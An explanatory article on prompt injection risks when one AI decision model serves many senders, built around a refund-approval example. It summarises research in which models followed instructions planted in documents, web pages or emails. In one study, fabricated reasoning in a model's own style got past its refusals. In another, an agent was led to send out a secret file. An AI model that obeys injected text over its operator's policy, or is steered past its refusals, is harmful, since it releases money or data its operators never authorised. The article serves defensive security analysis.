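# Open-Ended Input from Many Sources to One AI Decision Component: The Attack Surface and How to Limit It

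## What is a shared AI decision component, and who sends it input?

A decision component is an AI model inside a larger software system that acts on the model's answers. An answer may approve a refund, route a support ticket to a department, or hold a command until a person checks it. Organisations share a component when they let one deployment of the model decide for several parties: their own internal systems, partner companies, and customers or other end users. Many of these parties write in ordinary language, and the model has to find the facts of each case in what they send. Language models, which learn to interpret and produce language from large amounts of text, do this well enough to replace much hand-written logic. But because the model interprets free-form text, anyone whose words reach it has some chance of influencing its decisions.

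In *Jev in the Wild*, Ling, Xue and Ye (2026) examined 2,170 public software projects that use one such model, Jev, which they describe as a "reusable decision component". Typically, the application prepares the material and defines the question, the model answers, and the application uses the answer to control its next operation. Of these projects, 77% use Jev to judge an attribute of the input, 52% to score or rank, and 31% to select an action. An AI agent classified the projects, so the percentages are approximate.

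### One refund request, step by step

*TrustJev* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the parts with a small example. An administrator permits one-time service-fee refunds of up to $5. A person must review larger refunds and all other forms of compensation. A model reads the customer's email and selects Approve or Manual Review.

The $5 rule is the policy, which the component's operator sets for deciding cases. The email is evidence, material from outside the policy that supplies the facts of a case but has no authority to change the policy. Approve and Manual Review are the allowed answers, which the technical literature also calls options or candidates. Xu and colleagues write the whole input as x = (P, D, C), where P is the policy, D is the evidence and C is the list of candidates. The model scores each candidate, and a fixed rule then picks one, normally the one with the highest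 score.

Suppose a customer emails a shop to say that she paid a $3 service fee on an order that never arrived, and wants the fee back. The application sends the model her email, the policy and the two allowed answers. The model returns, say, a probability of 0.94 for Approve and 0.06 for Manual Review. Ordinary code then compares the 0.94 with a threshold the shop chose beforehand, perhaps 0.9, and only then instructs the payment service to issue the refund. If the probability had been 0.7, the same code would have put the case in a queue for staff. TuttoTech's *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026) describes the same division of labour for ticket routing. The model might give the billing department a probability of 0.95 for a message about a double charge, and the program then either forwards the ticket or asks a person, depending on the threshold.

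If the customer asks for $10 instead of $3, the correct answer changes to Manual Review. If she asks for $200 and adds an instruction to skip the checks and approve, the correct answer is still Manual Review. Xu and colleagues draw two requirements from cases like these. Evidence must not redefine the decision criteria (policy authority), and relevant facts must still be able to determine the answer (evidence responsiveness). Either requirement is easy to meet alone. For example, a component that ignored the email would never follow an instruction in it, but it would be useless because the amount is in the email.

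The consequences of a misreading by the model depend on the system's design. In TypeSafe's refund example for its product Jev, as summarised in AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), Jev estimates only whether the customer is asking for a refund, while application code checks eligibility and applies the limit. In Xu and colleagues' example, the model also applies the limit, so a misreading can release money directly.

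### Models that write and models that only choose

Developers currently build decision components in two ways. The older way is to ask a general language model, the kind that powers chatbots, for a decision. The model replies in text, so the application has to ask for a label, extract it from the reply and check that it is permitted. Companies gave decisions to general models well before specialised ones appeared. For example, an OpenAI customer story from the time of GPT-4 and o1-mini describes how the support company Decagon used GPT-4 for complex decisions and for processing requests to other software. Decagon's co-founder said the system handled 91% of one large customer's global support without a human, though this is a vendor's claim, not an independent measurement.

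A typed decision model removes that last step. It returns probabilities over answers that the caller has listed and writes no free text. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, define the interface by four elements:

- the state, which is the material about the case and may be free text or a data structure;
- one or more questions, each with an instruction;
- a finite set of options for each question, if the caller wishes with a rubric that explains what each option means;
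- a probability for every option, and sometimes a separate confidence figure.

The caller defines the options in each request, whereas a conventional classifier's categories are usually fixed during training. The model answers several questions about the same state in one run, each without access to the other answers. Its output is the probabilities, which the caller's code compares with thresholds. In the refund example, the customer's email is the state, the $5 rule goes into the question's instruction or the rubric, and the options are Approve and Manual Review.

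Jev started the current wave when it entered early access on 15 September 2026. Tang and Zheng report a published price of $0.042 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with no charge for output, and a vendor-stated response time of 70 to 500 milliseconds. A question can have at most 255 options. TypeSafe has not published the model's architecture or training data. Xu and colleagues describe Kev as an open, compact implementation that scores the candidates in a single pass through the network.

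OpenAI soon followed with its Decisions API (an API is an interface through which one program calls another). According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026), OpenAI showed it in limited preview on 29 September, opened a public beta on 6 October and made it generally available on 22 October. The API accepts text, images and structured data, and offers three question types. A predicate returns the probability that a statement is true, a choice picks from listed options, and a score places the input on an ordered scale. By 13 October Microsoft had released a competitor, Microsoft-Decision-1. Smith (2026) describes it in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* as a model for routing, classification, verification and similar work. TuttoTech also lists Perplexity's Decider and Cloudflare's Clef.

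The two forms differ less than the product names suggest. OpenAI's service runs on GPT-6 Luna, a general model that the company retuned for speed, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed in UA.News' *OpenAI opens Decisions API to all customers*. Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers from the first nine days after Jev's release and found no independent accuracy advantage for the typed output over reading label probabilities from a comparable language model. Jev's clearest gains were in speed and cost. Nine days of research on one hosted model is limited evidence, but nothing in it suggests that a typed model processes a refund email in a fundamentally safer way than a chatbot's model does.

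### Closed answers, open-ended input

Input is closed when the designer can list every valid form in advance. Examples are an amount between 0 and 500 with two decimals, an order number in a fixed format, or a reason code from a menu. Open-ended input is free text or loosely structured data for which no such list exists, such as an email, a scanned complaint letter, a line in an error log, or a warehouse worker's typed note.

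A typed decision model limits what the output can be, but the caller decides how open the input is. Even input in a data format can be open. A record may have a numeric field for the amount, a currency code from a fixed list, and a "notes" field that accepts any sentence in any language. Xu and colleagues describe inputs that range from structured fields, through partly structured logs, to plain reports, including tool results that mix fields and free text. Open input can produce cases that fit none of the allowed answers. For these cases, OpenAI advises developers to add a fallback option such as "other", according to TuttoTech. In the refund example, the fallback option is Manual Review.

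### Why organisations share one component

Cost is the best-documented reason. AI Engineer, citing TypeSafe, reports that the recruitment marketplace Jack & Jill replaced a general model with Jev for the first screening of candidates and cut its token costs from about 76 cents to 9 cents per 1,000 candidates. According to UA.News, the language-tutoring company Speak told TechCrunch that OpenAI's service shortened the time between actions from 1.4 seconds to 0.13 seconds. Savings like these, in money and time, give a company a reason to use such a component. Sharing one among many senders also saves the expense of building, testing and monitoring a separate component for each.

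Consistency is another motive for sharing a component. A shop would like to apply the same rule to a $4 claim whether it arrives by email or through a partner's system, and using one component with one policy text makes that more likely. Even so, identical input can get different results. In one study that Tang and Zheng cite, 4 of 510 labels from Jev changed when it received exactly the same input again.

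This setup is also easier to maintain. If the shop raises its limit from $5 to $8, someone edits one sentence in one place. Ling and colleagues point out that a traditional classifier often needs new data and new training when its categories change, whereas a model like Jev takes its categories from the request. Free text also makes it easier to connect new senders. Xu and colleagues note that a model's ability to interpret language can spare developers from writing rules by hand for each source's phrasing. A partner can start sending claims without first agreeing on a form. That convenience is a large part of the appeal, but it also means nobody has to write down what the partner may send.

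It is hard to say how many organisations already run one component for internal systems, partners and end users together. Of the projects for which Ling and colleagues could identify a purpose, 69.7% use Jev for two or more purposes, which shows reuse within an application. Their published results do not include the number of parties that write to each component, and their data does not cover private commercial systems.

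### Three senders and many authors

A hypothetical shop that uses the $5 rule shows what sharing involves. The shop sells its own goods and those of partner merchants, charges a service fee on each order, and runs a single refund component. The component receives input from three senders (the parties or systems that deliver it): the shop's internal order system, a partner merchant and a customer. The table shows how the three would plausibly differ.

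| Sender | How the shop identifies it | What binds it | What it usually sends | What someone could gain by misleading the component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal order system | A credential that the shop's own engineers issue | Company rules and employment contracts | Order records, status codes, staff notes | Staff could clear a backlog or hide a mistake |
| Partner merchant | An access key for the merchant's company | A commercial agreement | Claims and messages in the merchant's own format | The merchant could please its buyers at the shop's expense |
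| Customer | An account login, or only an email address | Terms of service | Emails, chat messages, web forms, photographs | A refund that the rule does not allow |

The last column covers the motives of the people behind each sender, since software has none. Xu and colleagues describe a worry similar to the entry for internal staff. In an application they are exploring, a model reads alerts from an organisation's own units, assigns each a severity and selects a team to deal with it. The units could insert instructions in their alerts that play down a serious incident, or that move a routine one up the queue to get priority support. Internal senders are easier to identify and discipline, but their interests may still conflict with the rule.

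The table describes only who delivers the input. The author, meaning the person or program that wrote the words, may be somebody else. Suppose a shopper types a sentence into the delivery-instructions box at checkout, and the order system later passes the order record, including that sentence, to the refund component. The order system is the sender and the shopper is the author. The credential proves only that the record came from the order system, not who wrote the sentence.

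A single state commonly mixes input from several sources. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* illustrates Jev with a state that combines a customer's card transactions, some account information and the customer's last message, followed by the question of whether the customer wants a refund. A bank, a company database and a member of the public have all contributed to that state. The partner merchant in the hypothetical shop will likewise forward complaints written by its own buyers. Sometimes another model writes the state. *DICE* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which a language model reads the source documents and writes the state that Jev receives. In one of its test cases, this intermediate step moves a credential's expiry date forward. Jev then answers the question correctly for the state it received, but the application still reaches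 the wrong decision.

In security engineering, the attack surface is the set of ways an outsider can send something into a system or get something out of it. The shop's inputs include the support mailbox, the merchant's connection, and the delivery-instructions box, which nobody designed as an entrance to the refund component. Its outputs include the refund itself and any probability or explanation the shop displays. A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parties, or parts of a system, that deserve different degrees of trust. One lies between the customer's mail program and the shop's server, where engineers expect it. Another lies inside the order record, between the fields the shop's software filled in and the one the shopper filled in.

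Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from its operator's instructions. Those instructions and the evidence are both in natural language, so a sentence in the evidence can work as an instruction. Xu and colleagues cite experiments showing that such text can change Jev's choice. The injection is direct if the attacker addresses the model, as when a customer emails the refund component and tells it to ignore the limit. It is indirect if the text is in material that the model reads while doing its work. Dong and colleagues credit Greshake and colleagues with showing that indirect injections can compromise applications by crossing the boundary between outside data and trusted instructions.

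Lying about the facts is different from inserting an instruction. If a customer asks for $3 back and falsely claims that the order never arrived, the component may apply the policy perfectly and still pay her. Xu and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only when the inserted text leaves the relevant facts unchanged and the model still picks the wrong answer. The shop loses money in both cases, but checking the delivery record can expose the lie. That check doesn't help when someone uses the delivery-instructions box to instruct the model to approve every refund on the account, because the delivery record may be accurate.

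## Why does each added sender widen the range of unexpected requests?

Suppose the shop's refund component served only customers and the internal order system until the shop connected its partner merchant. Adding this one sender widened the range of unexpected requests for five reasons. The component has to accept more kinds of input, its sources can contradict each other in more ways, and assumptions that held for the earlier senders may fail for the merchant. An attacker also has one more channel, or route into the component, to choose from, and every channel leads to the same power to release money.

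### Free text has no grammar to check it against

A program that checks its input needs a definition of valid input. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) treats that definition as a language in the mathematical sense, the set of all strings the program should accept. The checking code is then a recogniser, which accepts the strings in the language and rejects the rest.

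Language-theoretic security, the approach of Sassaman and colleagues, builds on the fact that some languages are much harder to recognise than others. A checker with a small, fixed memory can recognise an order number in a set format. Nested data, such as brackets within brackets, needs a checker that can track how many levels are still open. For the most powerful languages, no algorithm can decide validity for every input. Sassaman and colleagues conclude that if a program has no simple way to parse its valid inputs, nobody can secure it in practice, because programmers' checks will not match what they believe they have checked.

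SQL, the language in which programs query databases, is one example. Developers often tried to keep malicious SQL out with regular expressions, text patterns that can describe only the simplest class of language. These patterns were too weak for SQL from the start, and a later extension to SQL made the general problem undecidable. The remedy was to define a small, safe subset of SQL for each application and generate a parser for it.

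A shared component has to accept everything that any of its senders may legitimately send. If the order system sends fixed-format records and the merchant sends only amounts and reason codes, the input is still easy to check, since the merchant's access key shows which format to expect. Once any sender may write free text, the component has to accept practically any string, so a format check can reject almost nothing. For example, a request to change an address, a poem, and a demand to approve every refund on an account are all well-formed emails.

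The mathematics does not fully apply here, because undecidability is a property of formally defined problems and nobody has formally defined "a message that gives the facts of a refund case". The practical result is similar, though. Ordinary code can check an email's length and encoding, but someone or something has to interpret the email to tell whether it belongs. In this system the model does that, so the component that needs protection also judges the input.

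Adding the merchant expanded what a message could legitimately mean, though not the set of possible strings, since customers already wrote free text. "We accept liability for order 5512, please credit the buyer" would have been a strange email from a customer, and staff might have noticed it, but it is routine from a merchant.

### More sources can contradict each other in more ways

With *n* sources, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that can conflict, so going from three sources to twelve raises the number of pairs from 3 to 66. In the refund example, the order system might record a parcel as delivered while the merchant reports it lost and the customer complains that it arrived broken.

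*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same growth for instructions of different privilege. Its coding tests give a model twelve style instructions, for example to indent with two spaces or with four, and a ranking that decides which instruction wins. The instructions contradict each other openly and contain no disguised attacks, yet even the best models tested passed fewer than half of the tasks. Twelve instructions form 66 pairs, so 66 is the upper limit on conflicts between them. The coding tasks averaged only 9.8 conflicts each, because instructions on different subjects, such as indentation and quotation marks, cannot contradict each other.

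The shop's own figure would also be lower than the formula suggests. Suppose its twelve sources are the order system, the customers (counted as one source) and ten merchants. If each claim concerns a single merchant, two merchants never contradict each other in the same case, so only 21 kinds of pair remain, and each new merchant adds two. The number grows faster if a claim can involve several merchants, as when one order contains goods from three of them.

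### An assumption that was safe for one sender fails for another

The code around the model also relies on assumptions, many of them unwritten. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, note that assumptions can change over time, so something that was not an error can become one. The shop's programmers may have assumed that the amount field always holds a number, because the order system fills it from the checkout. But the merchant's staff type the amount themselves, and one day somebody enters "same as last week". If the programmers screened only the email text for suspicious instructions, the amount field now carries unscreened text to the model.

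Howard, Pincus and Wing's *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* analyses a flaw of this type in MSHTML, the part of Windows that displayed web pages. Its designers intended it to handle embedded objects of any length, but because of a missing check it worked correctly only up to 512 bytes, a limit that appeared nowhere in the design. A longer object could make the computer run an attacker's code.

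Assumptions also fail when two programs interpret the same input differently. Sassaman and colleagues describe a certificate, the file a website uses to prove its identity, that listed several names. The OpenSSL software returned only the first name, which belonged to the attacker. Internet Explorer accepted the same certificate for two banks, and Firefox accepted it for any site. The shop could face a milder version of this problem if a merchant's claim contains two amounts. Its code might log the first while the model bases its decision on the second.

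Programmers have long followed the internet pioneer Jon Postel's advice to be "liberal in what you accept from others". *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* (Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, 2012) argues that misreadings of this advice helped insecurity to spread. A language model is extremely liberal in what it accepts. It will interpret a half-empty or contradictory record where a strict parser would stop with an error, so the shop never sees the error that would have shown its assumption no longer held.

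Internal senders can also send unexpected requests. In *Beyond Planted Bugs in "Trusting Trust"*, Bratus, Darley and colleagues (2014) warn that programmers can't trust even their own code if it receives arbitrary input from the internet. The shop's order system receives such input through the delivery-instructions box.

### An attacker chooses the weakest channel

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, groups attackers by how they gain access. Some write to the system directly, some control content that the system later retrieves, and others are insiders, have compromised a partner's service, or have tampered with software the system depends on. A shop that connects a merchant becomes exposed to anyone who compromises that merchant's service. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) represents such alternatives as branches of a tree that meet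 at an "OR" node, which means an attacker needs only one branch to reach the goal.

A calculation with invented figures shows the effect. Suppose a harmful request gets through the internal connection with a probability of 0.1% per attempt, through the customer mailbox with 1%, and through the merchant's connection with 5%. One independent attempt on each channel succeeds somewhere with a probability of

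1 − (0.999 × 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 6.0%.

Most of that comes from the merchant's connection, so an attacker who knows this would stop trying the others. Twenty independent attempts there succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

An attacker who made twenty attempts would have about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once through the mailbox, and about a 2% chance through the internal connection. Adding the merchant's channel raised the attacker's best chance from 18% to 64%, even though the two older channels were no weaker than before.

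Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. If the three channels tend to fail together, for instance because the same wording misleads the model wherever it arrives, the 6.0% falls towards 5%, the figure for the weakest channel alone. Repeating a message may also help an attacker little. In the study that Tang and Zheng cite, Jev almost always gave the same answer to the same input, so twenty copies of one message would be barely more likely to succeed than one. The 5% could also be an average across attackers, a tenth of whom write in a style that works half the time while the rest write in one that never works. An attacker picked at random would then succeed within twenty attempts only about 10% of the time.

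Correlation can also help the attacker. Someone who finds a wording that works can reuse it with a far better chance than 5%. An attacker who learns from each refusal also improves, so the overall chance of success can exceed 64%.

### Every channel leads to the same privileges

Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) explain in *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface* that an attacker who exploits part of a program gains the privilege it runs with. In the refund component, that privilege is the same for every channel. A message from a free email account and a record from the order system both reach a model whose answer can release a payment. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) observe in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

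A new channel therefore exposes old flaws, even if its own code is perfect. For example, the browser and the mail program both passed documents to MSHTML, so an attacker could reach the MSHTML flaw with a web page or an email.

Sharing a component can also increase its privileges, because it needs enough authority to serve all its senders. Suppose the merchant's contract allows goodwill payments of up to $50. If the shop gives the component access to a $50 payment function, a misleading customer email may also be able to trigger it. A program that someone tricks into using its authority for them is called a confused deputy, and each privilege added for one sender is another that the other senders could exploit this way. Dehghantanha advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. On that assumption, the possible loss depends on what the component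 can do, regardless of who sent the instruction.

### Measuring the attack surface before and after

Security researchers have tried to measure how exposed a system is by scoring the ways into it. Michael Howard of Microsoft listed 17 Windows features that attackers were likely to use, such as open network connections and guest accounts, and Pincus and Wing later added three. Each feature has a weight. A network socket counts 1.0, while a background service counts 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights. The sum is the relative attack surface. Howard and colleagues found that a default installation of Windows Server 2003 scored much lower than earlier versions. Switching on its web server raised the score only slightly, whereas the same step had raised it dramatically in Windows NT 4.0, so how engineers connect a component can matter as much as whether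 they connect it.

Manadhata and Wing replaced the list of features with a general definition. A system's attack surface consists of three sets:

- entry and exit points, the pieces of code that receive data from outside or send data out, directly or through other code;
- channels, the means of connecting to the system;
- untrusted data items, stored data that the system shares with a possible attacker.

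The table applies the definition to the refund component.

| Part of the attack surface | Before the merchant joins | Added with the merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Entry points | Code that reads customer emails; code that reads order records | Code that reads merchant claims |
| Exit points | Code that calls the payment service; code that sends the customer the decision | Code that returns the decision to the merchant |
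| Channels | Support mailbox; internal connection | Merchant's connection |
| Untrusted data items | Order records with shoppers' delivery instructions | Stored claims with buyers' complaints attached |

Adding a sender enlarges every row and removes nothing. Manadhata and Wing prove that in such a case, all else being equal, the larger system is open to every potential attack on the smaller one and at least one more. They count any sequence of events that includes an input or an output as a potential attack, even if it does no harm. The proof therefore shows that the larger system offers more opportunities for attack, but it doesn't address how likely damage is.

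An analyst scores each resource by dividing its damage potential (the harm an attacker can do with it) by the effort needed to gain access to it. In practice, the analyst assigns numbers to privileges and access rights, then adds up the ratios separately for code, channels and data. Suppose every entry point of the refund component has a damage potential of 6, since all of them can lead to a payment. Suppose also that the effort is 6 for order records, which require a company credential, 3 for merchant claims, which require the merchant's key, and 1 for emails, which require only an email address. The scores are then 1, 2 and 6, so adding merchant claims to the other two raises the total for entry points from 7 to 9.

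That calculation uses the sender's credentials, but an attacker may only need to write the text that the sender passes on. A shopper can write in the delivery-instructions box and a buyer can complain to the merchant, each with an effort of 1. All three entry points then score 6, which triples the merchant's contribution and raises the total from 12 to 18.

These numbers are subjective, as Manadhata and Wing acknowledge about their own. They also show that the sum can mislead. A system with 1,000 entry points that score 1 each gets a higher total than a system with one entry point that scores 999, although the second is intuitively more dangerous, so they compare only similar systems. A larger attack surface means that attackers can probably exploit the software's existing flaws with less effort or to greater effect, not that the software has more flaws.

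The attack surface score may not change when a second merchant sends free text through the same connection and code, because that merchant adds no entry point. Yet the new merchant brings its own vocabulary, habits and possible contradictions. The method can capture part of this added variety through the type of data. Manadhata and Wing give a file a higher damage potential than a Windows registry entry because a file can contain executable code. By the same logic, a notes field that can contain instructions should have a higher damage potential than a menu of reason codes.

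### Requests that nobody meant as attacks

Many unexpected requests would arrive even without attackers. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit or accidentally trigger, and the threat model of Howard and colleagues also includes benign failures. A wrong payment costs the shop the same whether the message that led to it was honest or dishonest.

Some honest messages are out of scope. For example, a customer might write to the refund address to change a delivery date, or a merchant might write, "Please approve our new shipping rates." Neither message is a refund request, so both belong in Manual Review, which lengthens the queue for staff. But the merchant's message contains the word "approve" and asks for something a company might well approve, so a model could plausibly choose the wrong answer.

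Formats can change without warning. For example, after a merchant updates its accounting software, amounts may arrive in cents instead of dollars. A $4 claim then appears as 400 and goes to Manual Review, which wastes time but no money. A change in number format can cost more. In much of Europe "1.200" means one thousand two hundred, but a component set up for American notation may read it as $1.20, which is below the $5 limit. Such errors come in batches because every claim the merchant sends after the update has the same fault.

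Ambiguous wording can produce unexpected requests even when nothing has changed. If a customer writes, "You charged me the $3 fee twice, please refund it," then "it" could mean one fee, which is within the refund limit, or both, which would exceed it. Added senders make this worse because they bring their own shorthand. One warehouse may use "RTS" for "return to sender" and another for "ready to ship", and the two meanings suggest opposite conclusions about whether the customer has the goods.

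Added senders also bring cases unlike those the shop tested. If it chose its 0.9 threshold after trials with customers' emails about single purchases, it doesn't know how often a score of 0.9 is right for merchants' claims about subscriptions. The policy may not cover these claims either, because it permits one-time refunds of a service fee, and a subscription can include the fee every month.

An attacker looks for the weakest channel, but the number of accidents depends on how much honest traffic each channel carries and how often the component misjudges it. Suppose customers send 9,000 messages a month and the component misjudges 0.1% of them, while the merchant sends 1,000 and the component misjudges 2%. The shop can expect 9 errors a month from customers' messages and 20 from the merchant's, so the merchant sends a tenth of the traffic but accounts for more than two thirds of the errors.

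Customers will not report every mistake. One whose valid claim is refused will probably write again, but one who receives money by mistake has less reason to. An accident can also become an attack if a buyer notices that a certain phrase produced an undeserved refund and uses it again.

### Is one shared entrance easier to guard?

A security engineer could object that the shop is better off with one entrance than with three, because staff then have one log to watch and one place to repair. The evidence partly supports this. Nagaraja and Bahsi scored a model of a medical assistant, rather than attacks on a running system, and found that very different attacks often converged on a few choke points, where a single control weakened many routes at once. Similarly, fixing the one component with the MSHTML flaw closed both the web route and the email route. Language-theoretic security adds another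 reason, which is that using a single parser avoids disagreements between parsers. Programs disagreed about the certificate because each had its own parser, and for complex languages no general method can confirm that two parsers agree.

With the invented probabilities, a control at the shared entrance that cuts the success rate on every channel by 90% would lower the weakest channel's rate from 5% to 0.5%. The chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts on that channel succeeds would fall from 64% to about 10%. The same control on the customer mailbox alone would leave that chance at 64%.

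The argument holds if all input passes through the shared entrance, including text from the delivery-instructions box, and if somebody reads the log. The log must also show who sent each piece of text, so that staff can suspend one merchant without shutting down the service for everyone. Any fix also has to work for all the senders. A filter that blocks every message containing the word "approve" might protect the mailbox but also stop a large share of the merchant's honest claims.

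The argument fails when senders who share an entrance also share authority, because one undetected flaw then exposes everything the component is allowed to do for any of them. The shop can avoid this by sending all input through one monitored entrance and setting a separate payment limit for each sender behind it, whether or not it splits the component.

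## How can text from one source change a decision that belongs to another?

The $5 limit belongs to the shop, and nothing a customer or merchant writes should be able to change it. A conventional program can easily guarantee this because the limit is in the code and the email is only a value the code examines. With a language model, the application joins the policy, the order record and the email into one text, which the model processes as a single sequence of tokens.

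### How a model can tell who wrote what

In the refund example, the sequence might start with the policy, continue with the order record (including anything the shopper typed into the delivery-instructions box) and end with the email. Three features of the sequence indicate where each part came from:

- role markers, special tokens that open each part and assign it a role, such as system for the operator's instructions, user for the person writing to the model, or tool for material that another program returned;
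- position, since the operator's text usually comes first;
- labels in ordinary words, such as "Customer email".

Anyone can type a label, but outsiders normally can't insert a genuine role marker. Even so, the model processes a marker as another token, and nothing in that processing prevents text after a tool marker from influencing the answer as strongly as text after a system marker. Developers train models to give some roles priority over others, so the protection markers give depends on how well that training worked.

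Some applications may not clearly mark which text came from which source. According to *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025), many services join their own instructions, the user's question and the text of an uploaded file without strict separation. The researchers planted one instruction at a time in the middle of a Word document, uploaded it to seven services and asked for a summary. The results varied widely by service. Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi followed all four instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed two, Perplexity followed one, and Claude Sonnet 4 and ChatGPT 4o followed none. Because the researchers used the public web interfaces, they could only infer that poor separation was the cause.

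A typed decision model has separate fields for the state and the question. When a general language model makes the decision, as in OpenAI's Decisions API, the contents of those fields probably still end up in one sequence, so the separation may be weaker than it looks.

### Why a message can pass for an instruction

Until 2023, researchers mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection. They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so processing a stranger's text becomes similar to running a stranger's code. They found that invisible instructions on a web page could affect Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user had it open beside the page.

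Each delivery route they listed has a counterpart in the refund component. An attacker can leave text where the system will read it later, such as the delivery-instructions box, or send it directly by email. Someone else may pass it on unknowingly, as when a merchant's clerk pastes a buyer's complaint into a claim. The text can also be inside an image, such as a photograph of damaged goods.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, suggest why role markers don't prevent this. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the markers for each of five roles: system, user, tool, the model's own reasoning, and its reply. They then trained a simple classifier, which they call a role probe, to identify the marker from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probe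 could learn only how the markers changed those numbers.

They first applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening, processed by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers, the probe assigned the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% after they removed every marker, and 85% when they marked the whole conversation as user text. The text's style produced the same internal pattern as the marker, and outweighed the marker when the two conflicted. In a larger test on four open models, text in a user's style scored 76 to 88% as user text even when marked as tool output.

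Ye and colleagues call this role confusion: untrusted text that imitates a role gains that role's authority. To test whether it matters for attacks, they tried 1,000 times to get an agent to send out a secret file. They planted the same command in web pages each time and varied only the text around it, which in some versions claimed that the command came from the user. They then grouped the attempts by how strongly the probe scored the command as user text. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest.

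Another of their attacks added fabricated reasoning, in the target model's own style, to a harmful request. It succeeded in 17 to 52% of attempts on the GPT-5 models and in more than 80% on three other OpenAI models. These models had refused nearly every such request without the added reasoning. When the researchers had the same arguments rephrased without that style, average success fell from 61% to 10%. This is stronger evidence than the web-page test because the argument stayed the same while the style changed. In the web-page test, a claim about the source could also have persuaded the model in a way the probe doesn't measure.

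Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist known attacks mainly by recognising familiar patterns, rather than by recognising that the text comes from a source without authority. If so, the refund component might ignore a crude order to approve everything and still follow one in an unfamiliar form. Position had the most effect on whether the probe identified a passage as system text. The further the passage was from the start, the less it resembled system text to the probe, and adding system markers made no difference. The component is therefore less likely to mistake an email near the end of the sequence for the shop's policy, but it may also fail to recognise the last clauses of a long policy as policy. The study probed four open models of moderate size, none of them a typed decision model.

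### Which of two conflicting instructions wins

The simplest way to test a source's authority is to give a model two conflicting instructions. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li et al., 2026) combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible rules, such as "at least 10 sentences" and "less than 5 sentences". The system message contained the rule that should take priority, and the user message contained the other. Given only one rule, six models from 2024 followed it in 74.8 to 90.8% of cases. Given both, they followed the system message's rule in only 9.6 to 45.8% of cases on average. The highest single result was 63.8%, for GPT-4o when the system message included an instruction to always follow the rule.

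Geng and colleagues also put both rules in one user message and attributed them to sources of different standing: a chief executive and an intern, a *Nature* article and a personal blog, or a majority of experts and a minority. Among replies that obeyed exactly one rule, GPT-4o-mini followed the source with higher standing in 70.0 to 77.8%, compared with 47.5% for a rule in the system message. They conclude that social standing influences models more than message roles do.

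The comparison is not entirely fair because the system's rule always came first and in a separate message, whereas the researchers varied the order and attribution of the other rules. With that variation, an attribution that had no effect should score about 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the chief executive in only 32.4% of cases, so the title didn't help there. Expert consensus was the only attribution that scored above 60% on all three models tested. That is still a concern for the shop, because a merchant can easily write that most of the industry handles a claim in a certain way.

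In the paper's earlier version (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025), numbering the two rules and stating which had priority raised GPT-4o's obedience from 47.0% to 71.4%. However, the shop can't number an instruction it doesn't know is in the email.

A system message usually differs from a user message in position, role marker and wording, so a test like this can't show which of the three makes the difference. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) presents WhoWins, a benchmark released in October 2026 that separates them. It has 1,080 scenarios of five types: which tool to call first, where to write a file, how to format an answer, in which order to take three steps, and whether to refuse an action. Each instruction comes from one of five sources: the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result or a note saved from an earlier session. The wording of the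 instruction stays the same while its delivery changes. In one trial, each source required a different capitalisation for the field names in a data file, and the model Qwen3-8B followed the tool result.

The researchers ran seven experiments on 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most ran both with and without a reasoning step, making 26 configurations in all. Ordinary code scored all 1,887,356 replies. The table shows the main results by model family. Percentages are shares of decided replies, meaning those in which the model followed one of the conflicting instructions.

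| Measure | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two instructions wins, both in one message | 72.42–90.29% | 79.56–94.66% | 75.07–76.27% |
| First of two instructions wins, in separate messages | 25.04–48.48% | 22.95–62.65% | 53.15–53.40% |
| Operator's instruction, sent first, beats a later one | 6.07–17.35% | 11.66–41.50% | 62.94–75.73% |
| Operator's loss from using the system message instead of a labelled user message (tool and file tasks) | 6.41–48.75 points | 8.70–29.59 points | 10.96–14.15 points |

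All the models followed the first of two conflicting instructions 72.42 to 94.66% of the time when both were in one message, but only 22.95 to 62.65% of the time when each had its own message. A programmer at the shop who puts a merchant's note and a buyer's complaint in one message instead of two, probably regarding this as a formatting choice, could therefore change which one the model follows.

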